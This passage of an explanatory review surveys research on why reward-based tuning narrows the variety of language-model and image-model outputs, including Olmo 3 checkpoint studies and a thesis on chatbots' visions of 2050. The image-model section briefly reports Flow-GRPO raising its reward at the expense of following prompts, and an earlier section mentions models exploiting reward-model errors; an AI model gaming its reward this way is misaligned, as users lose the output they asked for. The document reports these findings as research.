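GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimum of the training objective often does not give a high probability to every high-reward answer. A model can thus lose variety because training worked as specified.

One reason is that the optimum weights answers exponentially by reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which is a β of 1,000. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, the optimum makes it more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Even if people preferred one answer only 55 to 45, the model would almost never give the other.

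Equal rewards do not solve the problem, because they leave the base model's proportions unchanged whatever the penalty strength β. In one simulation, a correct answer that started out 15 times as likely as another correct answer was still 15 times as likely after training. This matters especially for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but does not make the less common correct answers any more likely relative to the common ones.

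If raters prefer the rarer kind of answer, though, preference tuning can make a model more varied. Two answers become equally likely when β × reward gap equals the logarithm of their base odds. For the base model that describes different institutions 80 per cent of the time, that happens at a β of about 6.9. Raising β from zero to 6.9 moves the model from 80:20 to an even split, and raising it further reduces variety again by favouring the kind that was originally rarer. Tuning therefore widens a model's range only if β suits the particular reward gap, and no single value will suit every pair of answers.

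Many researchers offer another explanation for the narrowing, the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, the form in the RLHF objective, averages over the tuned model's own answers and mainly penalises those that are unlikely under the distribution it is compared with. Forward KL averages over that other distribution's answers and mainly penalises leaving some of them out. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two humps, reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while forward KL stretches it over both. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL.

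GX-Chen and colleagues object that a bell curve fits one hump only because it can't fit two. A language model is flexible enough to fit both, so the best fit under either form of KL is the optimum itself. If that optimum has only one hump, switching forms won't restore the other. Lambert describes mode-seeking as a benefit, since reinforcement learning can move one peak towards higher reward without disturbing the model's other knowledge. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse where training would end, whereas *Beyond Mode Collapse* is about training that stops exploring once it has found one good solution. The two explanations only partly overlap, and both could apply to the same model.

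### A liking for familiar text

Open-ended requests have many answers of similar quality, so small biases among raters can decide which ones survive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Their model of the reward is

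reward = true quality + α × ln π_base(y) + noise

where the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity and α measures how much raters care about it. Putting this into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

Any positive α exaggerates the existing differences in the probabilities the base model assigns to answers. For answers of equal quality, this works much like lowering the temperature. If αβ is 1, the effect resembles a temperature of 0.5.

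Typicality bias could narrow the range of futures even when raters don't care which future they read about. Suppose the base model describes today's institutions and different institutions equally often. Today's institutions appear in 10 stock versions with a probability of 5 per cent each, and different institutions in 50 versions with a probability of 1 per cent each. If all the versions are equally good and αβ is 1, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share for today's institutions from 50 to 83 per cent. Their share rises because the base model describes them in fewer versions, each of which is more probable.

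To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical answer tended to score higher on helpfulness. Their estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

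This is good evidence that α is positive, but those values can't be put directly into the formula for the optimum, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality per token in this test, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. α may also include some preference for good writing, since the more typical of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the narrowing in any actual model comes from typicality bias.

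### Feedback during training

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (January 2026) proposed that the training process itself causes outputs to concentrate. Training maximizes expected return, which is the average reward with each outcome weighted by its current probability. When a model learns from its own samples, training reinforces a good outcome that the model produces often more than an equally good one that it produces rarely, so the common outcome becomes even more common.

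They prove this for a simplified case, in which the model picks one outcome from a list and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward:

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A × advantage of A − p_B × advantage of B

An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model describes today's institutions 50 per cent of the time, different institutions 30 per cent of the time, and produces nonsense the remaining 20 per cent. Both kinds of institutions earn a reward of 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average is 0.8 and each kind has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying probability by advantage gives 0.10 for today's institutions and 0.06 for different ones, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though raters like them equally.

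Sinha and colleagues also trained a model to move through a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. The model reached both goals early in training, so a failure to explore can't explain why, by the end, nearly all its attempts went to the goal with more paths.

Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the equation gives no change. The feedback requires some worse outcomes, and it weakens as training eliminates them. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, 50 to 30 in this case. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues write that such penalties oppose the collapse and soften it. Their result is most useful for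 explaining why training with a weak penalty might narrow a model further than one would expect from its rewards.

One proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. In a simplified case, each outcome's share of the answers then becomes proportional to its reward, so two equally good societies would each appear in half of them. On puzzles with several valid solutions, models trained this way found 44 per cent of the valid causal graphs, compared with 16 per cent for the standard method, and 90 per cent of the valid three-dimensional structures, compared with 32 per cent.

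Applying this to descriptions of 2050 would be harder. A program can check whether two causal graphs are the same, but someone has to decide when two societies count as the same outcome. Rewards from human comparisons also have no natural zero. Scores of 1.0 and 1.2 represent the same preference as 0.1 and 0.3, but shares in proportion to reward would be 45:55 in the first case and 25:75 in the second.

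### One reward for raters who disagree

A 55-to-45 split in raters' choices between two kinds of society could mean that every rater is nearly indifferent, or that 55 per cent firmly prefer one and 45 per cent the other. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them gives the same scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for facts that affect the raters' choices but are missing from the training data, such as who the rater was.

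Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others, on average. Suppose 40 per cent of raters like a high-tech city best and a farming village least, another 40 per cent have the opposite order, and both groups put a mildly reformed version of today's society in the middle. The remaining 20 per cent put mild reform first and are split on the other two. Mild reform then beats each rival 60 to 40, which gives it a reward about 0.41 higher than theirs, although only a fifth of the raters like it best. If the base model describes all three societies equally often, 43 per cent of the tuned model's answers describe mild reform at a β of 1, and 97 per cent do at a β of 10.

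Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but harms the poorer students a lot. If disagreement were only random noise that affected all answers alike, the reward model would rank answers by their average benefit. In general, though, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons, no matter how many are collected.

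*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the raters into groups. The best-fitting single reward reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. The paper derives a minimum for the mismatch between this reward and each group's own. This minimum is larger for groups that have more distinctive preferences or supply less of the data. In a test with film reviews, the majority of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, even though a review can be both positive and short.

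Averaging rewards across groups need not by itself make a model's outputs narrow. If the base model depicts two kinds of society equally often and β is 1, a reward averaged over two groups with opposed preferences still produces both kinds, at 55 and 45 per cent. Averaging determines which kind the model favours, and a high β then turns a modest tilt into answers that nearly all depict the same kind. A separate reward for each group would therefore help minorities only if developers also changed how the model combines the rewards or chooses between them.

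### Short of the optimum

Results about the optimum apply to training that has converged. Developers usually stop earlier, partly because a model trained too long against a reward model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The tuned model therefore ends up somewhere between the base model and the optimum, and β and the rewards do not determine how close it gets to the optimum.

The formula also treats each request separately, as though raters had compared answers to all of them, but they may never have seen a description of 2050. Training on other requests still changes how the model describes 2050, because it uses the same weights for every request. The theory doesn't predict how a preference for tidy recipes or polite emails would affect the societies the model describes.

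Instruction tuning can narrow a model's outputs even without a reward. Dierking and colleagues note that if the training data contain only one answer to a request, the best fit gives that answer a probability of one. If the data contain several answers to the same request, the best fit reproduces their proportions, so the variety of the outputs depends heavily on the variety of the examples. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that one line of Olmo 3 models lost most of its variety during instruction tuning, while a later stage of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changed variety very little.

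## Experiments that compare a model before and after tuning

Theory predicts the result of perfect tuning, but real training stops short of that and happens in several stages. Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same requests and see at which stage the model's answers become more alike.

### Early results

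*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first such comparisons. It found that a model's summaries were less varied after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone, both when the model summarised one text repeatedly and when it summarised many different texts. It found no meaningful difference in variety for general requests.

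Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, got a different result with stories. They gave story prompts from Reddit to successive checkpoints of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Instruction tuning barely changed variety, while DPO made sentence structures less varied and vocabulary more varied. Across six model families, the tuned versions used a wider vocabulary than their base models, but their grammar was less varied. Their meanings were also less varied, though the drop was smaller.

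Guo and colleagues think the difference in tasks explains most of the conflict between their results and Kirk's. They also collected only one story per prompt, which limits what they could find. If the prompts concern shipwrecks, weddings and robot uprisings, the stories will differ whatever the model does, and a model that told one fixed story about each subject would still score well. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much the answers would vary if a hundred people all asked for a description of society in 2050.

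### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from each checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, and most tasks had 500 prompts. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

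All the checkpoints descend from one base model. The Think models, which reason before they answer, learned from about 2.3 million worked examples generated by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six further models, called RL-Zero, went from the base model to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or DPO.

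The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's instruction tuning began from the Think model that had already lost 62 per cent of its variety. Instruct's smaller loss of 38 per cent therefore reflects a partial recovery, in which this round of training restored a median of 40 per cent of what the earlier round had removed. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources. Instruction tuning can evidently either increase or reduce a model's variety.

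DPO is the only stage in the study that trains on preferences. It removed 23 points from the Instruct line, or 37 per cent of the variety that line still had, but only about a tenth of what the Think line still had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little variety left to lose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points, though reinforcement learning then removed 37 points.

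### Stories and questions about values

The averages over 15 tasks combine results for stories and computer programs. Two of the tasks, WritingPrompts and PRISM, are closer to describing the year 2050. WritingPrompts consists of prompts for stories, and PRISM contains questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini compare the tuned models' answers with the base model's.

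| Checkpoint | Variety of stories | Stories preferred to base | Variety on PRISM | PRISM answers preferred to base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 0.540 | – | 0.408 | – |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 0.276 | 93.1% | 0.141 | 84.0% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 96.9% | 0.096 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 97.3% | 0.090 | 91.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 97.3% | 0.091 | 93.7% |

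The final models kept 37 per cent of the base model's variety in stories and 22 per cent on PRISM. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for 16 stories and from 4.6 to 1.6 for 16 answers on values. Most of the loss occurred before preference tuning. In the Instruct line, DPO accounted for 9 points of the loss in stories and 11 on PRISM, while the earlier stages accounted for 49 and 65.

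A reader who prefers the tuned model's story 97 times in 100 probably doesn't miss much of what the base model wrote, and some of the lost variety must have been rambling or irrelevant text. The win rates are also too close to 100% to show how much each later stage improved the stories, and the judge, itself a language model, may favour prose written by other language models. Still, the tuned stories are both better and more alike, so each reader gets a better story, but a large group of readers gets variations on fewer stories.

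Measures of variety in wording, by contrast, rose after tuning. A score for distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, went from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model's stories. Part of the rise may reflect the base model's tendency to repeat its own phrases. Anyone who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning more than tripled the variety. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern of richer vocabulary and less varied meaning.

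According to an inference classifier, contradictions between the Think model's answers on PRISM slightly outweighed implications, as they did for the base model, even though the answers had become much more alike by embedding distance. For the Instruct model, implications outweighed contradictions. The Think model's answers may therefore still express different positions in similar language, or they may just be inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which, and their measures do not identify which viewpoints disappeared. This matters because training on one-sided examples could remove a position altogether.

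The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their training rewarded results such as correct mathematics and working programs, but never good stories, so it changed the stories little. This is not evidence that RLHF would also preserve variety, because RLHF rewards the qualities that raters look for in a story.

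Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning and report that variety did not recover. This holds for PRISM, where the distance went from 0.091 to 0.102, and mostly for stories, where it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, for instance, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. However, the judge then preferred the summaries to human-written ones only 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38.2, so much of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

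### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Suppose a base model answers an arithmetic problem 16 times and gets it right eight times and wrong in eight different ways. Training that removes the mistakes lowers the measured variety without harming the user. To find out how much of the lost variety came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured the distance both among all answers and among only the correct ones. A drop in the second measurement means that the correct answers became more alike.

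The share of the loss that persisted among correct answers was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about their form, and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. In programming, the reported share was 38 per cent on the MBPP test and less than 10 per cent on the HumanEval test. These shares are rough. The published averages for MBPP imply a share closer to 62 to 65 per cent.

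On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers were more varied than the final Think model's, with Vendi scores of 1.7 and 1.3, even though the Think model had nearly twice as many correct answers to compare. Less variety makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, because its right answers agreed and its mistakes were scattered. The Think model started at 93 per cent and gained only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

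If a model depicts fewer futures after tuning, this comparison cannot show whether tuning removed plausible futures or mistakes, because nobody knows what 2050 will be like. An alternative is to set a standard of quality and measure diversity only among the answers that meet it. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Alexander Shypula and colleagues, 2025) does this and finds that preference-tuned models can then score higher on diversity than both base and instruction-tuned models.

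A tuned model can describe a greater number of distinct, readable futures than its base model even when tuning has severely narrowed its output. Suppose a base model writes a hundred accounts of 2050, of which 20 are readable and describe eight different societies. The tuned model also writes a hundred, of which 95 are readable and describe ten. A planner who reads all hundred would do better with the tuned model, but its readable accounts repeat each other far more. If a thousand people each read one readable account, the base model might give them a wider range of ideas.

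Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett (2024) raise a different objection in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from quality control and from longer answers that combine material a base model would have spread over several. A tuned model might answer every question about 2050 by describing a prosperous city, a farming village and a surveillance state. Its answers would be almost identical and would score near zero for variety, yet every reader would see three societies. A base model that described one of the three each time would score much higher, though each reader would see only one society.

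The embedding distances in the Olmo study cannot detect this. Lake and colleagues' argument is strongest for questions that can be answered with a survey of possibilities, and weaker for stories, which usually have a single setting. It also doesn't address what happens to a fourth society that the standard answer omits. To settle the question for 2050, researchers would have to list the societies within each answer as well as compare the answers with each other.

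### Convergence in the base model

A tuned model that keeps comparing time to a river may have learned the comparison during tuning, or tuning may have exposed a preference the model already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second explanation with three kinds of evidence.

The first experiment compared training stages using the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Each checkpoint of two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models gave 50 answers per request at a temperature of 1. The figures are average cosine similarities, so higher figures mean less variety.

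| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The requests that produced the most uniform answers after instruction tuning nearly always still did so at the end of training. Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence was established before preference tuning, which added only modestly to it. That seems right for Olmo 3, but in the Tülu models DPO cut the average distance between answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198 in the smaller model. Before DPO, the Tülu answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.73, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found between metaphors that expressed different ideas. If that scale carries over, the Tülu answers may not have converged much until DPO.

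This comparison also excludes base models, because they need special prompts before they will answer such requests. It cannot show whether instruction tuning created the similarity or revealed it.

#### Adding metaphors to the training data

In the next experiment, Fortier and colleagues manipulated the training data directly by tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models favour for them. The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors for each topic.

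The model still used some images more often than others. When Fortier and colleagues updated all its weights, a river appeared in 57 per cent of the metaphors for time and a photograph in 79 per cent of those for nostalgia. The most common image for each of the other three topics appeared in 20 to 31 per cent. Since the training examples had not supplied these images, the researchers infer that they came from pretraining.

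They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and asked for metaphors in exactly the words used in training. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1 and 12 per cent. When the image was implausible, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, the model did not pick it up at all. (These figures come from a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, but updating all the weights gave similar results.)

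In a follow-up experiment, Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, and the model learned it. Their conclusion that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is therefore too strong. Seven examples are less than 1 per cent of a set of about a thousand, and commercial training sets may well repeat a stock idea more often than that. A fairer conclusion is that a model needs far fewer examples to learn a familiar idea than a strange one.

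Adding a single implausible example apparently also made the model less likely to give its most common answer, an effect that the headline result obscures. With all the weights updated, adding the example cut the photograph's share from 79 to 32 per cent and the river's from 57 to 39, even though no cupcakes or sandwiches appeared in the answers.

#### Prompting the base model

The third experiment involved no tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the beginning of a sentence to complete, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions were varied and untidy, and compared time to things like a rubber band and a worm. Then the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, which made the text look like the start of a chat assistant's answer. With this addition, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions, while Olmo 3 and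 Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent, respectively.

The models can hardly have learned anything new from four friendly words, so they must already have had a tendency to produce rivers and thieves. Time was again an extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image accounted for between 16 and 56 per cent of the answers.

Examples in the prompt mattered just as much. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, such as life as a rollercoaster, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99 per cent of its answers. When it contained three coherent but less conventional metaphors, that share fell to 29 per cent, and the remaining answers used 26 other images. So the base model's answers can be narrow or broad in range, depending on a few lines of context.

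Tuning can also change which idea a model favours. When prompted as an assistant, the Llama base model favoured a time machine for nostalgia and a bridge for language. After instruction tuning on the small set of examples, it favoured a photograph for nostalgia and a map for language.

### Whether the two accounts are compatible

Karouzos and colleagues found that a base model lost most of its variety in tuning, while Fortier and colleagues found that base models were narrow to begin with. Both findings can be right because the studies used different baselines. In the Olmo study, the base model simply continued text, as base models ordinarily do. Fortier and colleagues got the narrowest answers when they made the base model write like an assistant. The 62 per cent loss would probably be smaller if the base model had been prompted that way too, but nobody has repeated the 15 tasks to find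 out by how much.

A low temperature can also exaggerate the gap between a varied base model and a concentrated tuned one. If a model gives one kind of society 80 per cent of the probability and another 20 at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 91 to 9 at 0.6, provided that a single token determines which kind appears, while an even split stays even. Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at a temperature of 1, though with a tighter limit on unlikely tokens, and found that the setting used in the study had lowered its variety by 11 per cent. They report no such check for the tuned models. The setting's effect on them would have to be very large to account for a 62 per cent loss, and Fortier and colleagues saw plenty of repetition in tuned models at a temperature of 1.

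The prompts also differ. Fortier and colleagues chose requests already known to produce similar answers, whereas a story prompt allows a much wider range of answers. Preferences as strong as the one for rivers may be rare in stories, or they may involve plots and settings that a search for single words would miss.

How much the training data affects variety remains disputed. If instruction tuning only reveals what a base model already prefers, broader data should make little difference. Yet the Instruct line regained 40 per cent of its lost variety when it was retrained on examples from more sources. But both lines ended with about the same variety, 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's, which may mean that something other than the data limits how far variety falls. Neither study can settle the question, because the two Olmo lines differ in many ways besides the breadth of their examples,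 and Fortier and colleagues changed only a handful of examples in a very small training set.

Most of the evidence fits an account in which pretraining supplies the favourite ideas, instruction tuning makes a narrow, assistant-like way of answering the default, and preference tuning usually narrows it further. This account also agrees with the theory, in which tuning multiplies proportions that the base model already has. If it is right, the choice of a prosperous city as the picture of 2050 comes largely from pretraining, while tuning determines how often users see it. To test this, researchers would need to ask every checkpoint for the same descriptions at the same temperature and prompt the base model in several ways.

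### Models that vary too much

All these comparisons treat the base model as the standard, but there is no particular reason to think its variety is the right amount. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use people as the standard instead. They measure the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same, and divide the model's probability by the human one. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

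For example, if people split evenly between two expectations for 2050, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the ratio is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36. Reversing the percentages gives the same ratio, because it measures only how varied the answers are.

Skobelev and colleagues asked four small models, which had already been instruction-tuned, questions from three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. Three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

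Training the models on people's actual answers then brought the median ratio to within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey, after about 3,000 examples. A small amount of training could make the ratio worse at first. On one survey, the median ratio for Qwen3.5-2B rose to 2.2 before coming back down.

On programming tasks, the two Qwen models' programs were too varied compared with human-written programs that a grading system had accepted, while the two Gemma models' programs were too similar to each other. Training on the human programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety. Some of the Qwen models' excess variety may come from mistakes, since the models' programs only had to parse as Python, whereas the human ones had to work.

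Their theory explains why either error can occur. When a model learns from a limited sample, the average collision ratio for the next token is

average ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / human collision probability

Variance is how much the fitted probabilities change from one training run to another, and bias is how far their average lies from the human probabilities. Neither of the first two terms can be negative, so they can only make the model's answers less varied. The alignment term is positive if the model's errors favour answers that people commonly give and negative if they favour rare ones, and a large negative value makes the model too varied. All three terms shrink as the model comes to match the human distribution. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human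 distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.1.

These results suggest that instruction tuning need not narrow a model. With enough examples, the tuned model reproduces their variety, which fits the partial recovery of the Instruct line. The results do not cover preference tuning, where more data would not help if the objective favours a narrow result. They also depend on training with thousands of human answers. Survey organisations have collected such answers to multiple-choice questions for decades, but someone would have to build a comparable collection of people's descriptions of 2050 and decide whose to include.

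### Preference-tuned image models

Developers also use people's choices to tune the image models that produce pictures of the future. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares FLUX.1 Dev, a public image model, before and after several methods of preference tuning. The reward model, HPS-v2.1, had learned from people's choices between pictures. Each of the 3,200 test prompts named a kind of face, artistic style, layout or photographic tone, and the scores measure how much of that variety appeared in the pictures. Higher scores mean more variety, except for faces, where lower scores do.

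| Feature | FLUX before tuning | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Two of the methods reduced variety on every measure, and Flow-GRPO removed three quarters of the range of styles. With Flow-GRPO, the model also learned to raise its reward from 0.310 to 0.367 at the expense of following the prompt, and its score on a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt specifies fell from 0.663 to 0.517. Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward model, HPS-v2.1, which gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. When they added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's score for range of styles recovered to 0.133.

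Preference tuning did not always make the pictures less varied. SRPO improved three of the four scores, though its reward was slightly lower than the original model's. D²-Align, the method Chen and colleagues propose, corrects the reward model's bias before training. It improved all four scores and the reward.

Because the prompts explicitly ask for variety, this tests steerability more than defaults. A narrowed model in this test draws much the same face when the prompts describe different people, or produces its usual glossy picture when the user wants black and white. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faces and camera angles in image models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several outputs for the same prompt against each other. In its experiments, models trained with the standard method lost variety early in training. According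 to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), such models gradually converge on the few kinds of picture that the reward model scores highest.

The reward can also work against an explicit request. *Position* (2025), a paper on tuning image models to an average taste, gives examples in which a newer reward model, HPSv3, scored a conventionally attractive picture above one that better matched the user's request. Someone who wants a drab or ugly city of 2050 might have trouble getting it from a model trained on such scores. None of these studies included requests for pictures of the future, so there is no before-and-after measurement of how preference tuning affects such pictures.

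Image models can also lose variety without preference tuning. *T-DIG* (2026), a study of ways to vary generated pictures, notes that common techniques for improving picture quality often reduce variety, and that distillation, which makes a model faster, reduces it further. A model may therefore have lost considerable variety before preference tuning begins.

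## Studies of the futures that models write and draw

A few researchers have asked models to write or draw the future and then studied which societies appear. Their work addresses the worry about 2050 more directly than studies of metaphors or lists of trees do. But nearly all of it tests commercial products whose base models outsiders cannot use, so most of the patterns they found have several possible causes.

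### Hopeful, secular and full of technology

Lantta's thesis is the most direct study. On 22 January 2025, Lantta asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 to "Describe a possible future in 2050", then repeated the request with "probable" and "preferable" in place of "possible". Each model wrote 12 descriptions of each type, for a total of 108. They ranged from about 200 to 800 words, and most were bulleted lists.

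Lantta had planned to start a new conversation for every description, but the results were "too similar to each other", so Lantta followed each first request with three more that asked for another future. Three quarters of the descriptions therefore answer a request for something different, and the collection probably makes the models look more varied than they are by default. The repetition that prompted this change is the thesis's most relevant observation about narrowing, but the thesis gives no figures for it.

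Lantta studies religion, and so looked for both religion and the "secular sacred", meaning things outside religion that people treat as sacred. Almost all of this content fell under six themes. Digital humanism is the idea that technology should serve human or ethical ends. Secular humanism covers purpose, human potential and community. Transhumanism covers enhanced bodies and minds, very long lives and space colonies. Holistic spirituality includes mindfulness and whole-person health, while ecospirituality covers harmony with nature and the value of all living things. The last theme, traditional culture and religion, includes heritage and "ancient wisdom". The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained each theme.

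| Theme | All | Possible | Probable | Preferable | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digital humanism | 81 | 72 | 86 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 92 |
| Secular humanism | 64 | 58 | 50 | 83 | 67 | 47 | 78 |
| Transhumanism | 62 | 69 | 67 | 50 | 72 | 58 | 56 |
| Holistic spirituality | 44 | 39 | 31 | 64 | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Ecospirituality | 35 | 31 | 14 | 61 | 56 | 11 | 39 |
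| Traditional culture and religion | 35 | 25 | 33 | 47 | 61 | 3 | 42 |

Only three of the 108 descriptions mentioned religion by name. None used the vocabulary of a major faith or the words "atheism" and "secular". Yet Lantta points out that mainstream forecasts expect large religious populations for decades to come. Environmental activism was also surprisingly rare, and so was superintelligent AI, although permanent settlements on the Moon and Mars were common.

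Some of this may reproduce how people talk. In a survey that Lantta cites, American students ranked religious groups as the least influential of 13 kinds of actor, and religion was not a significant theme in their descriptions of the future or in those of young Finns. The models may even mention such matters more often than young adults do. The models' optimism is harder to explain this way, because the young people in these studies were pessimistic about the future of the world, whereas the great majority of the models' descriptions were hopeful. Preference tuning could have produced this optimism if raters like cheerful answers, but it could also come from training data such as company brochures and technology journalism. Lantta favours the training data as the explanation for the secular, Western slant, but a study of finished chatbots can't test this.

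The type of future requested did affect what the models wrote. Ecospirituality appeared in 22 of the 36 preferable futures and only 5 of the 36 probable ones, while transhumanism was more common in the probable futures, which also included most of the dystopias. The preferable futures contained 140 occurrences of the six themes, against 106 for the possible futures and 101 for the probable ones. Lantta calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the occurrences are independent, but the descriptions of each type come from only nine conversations, and some themes tend to appear together. The evidence for an overall difference is therefore weaker than the 2 per cent figure suggests, though the gap in ecospirituality is large enough to take seriously.

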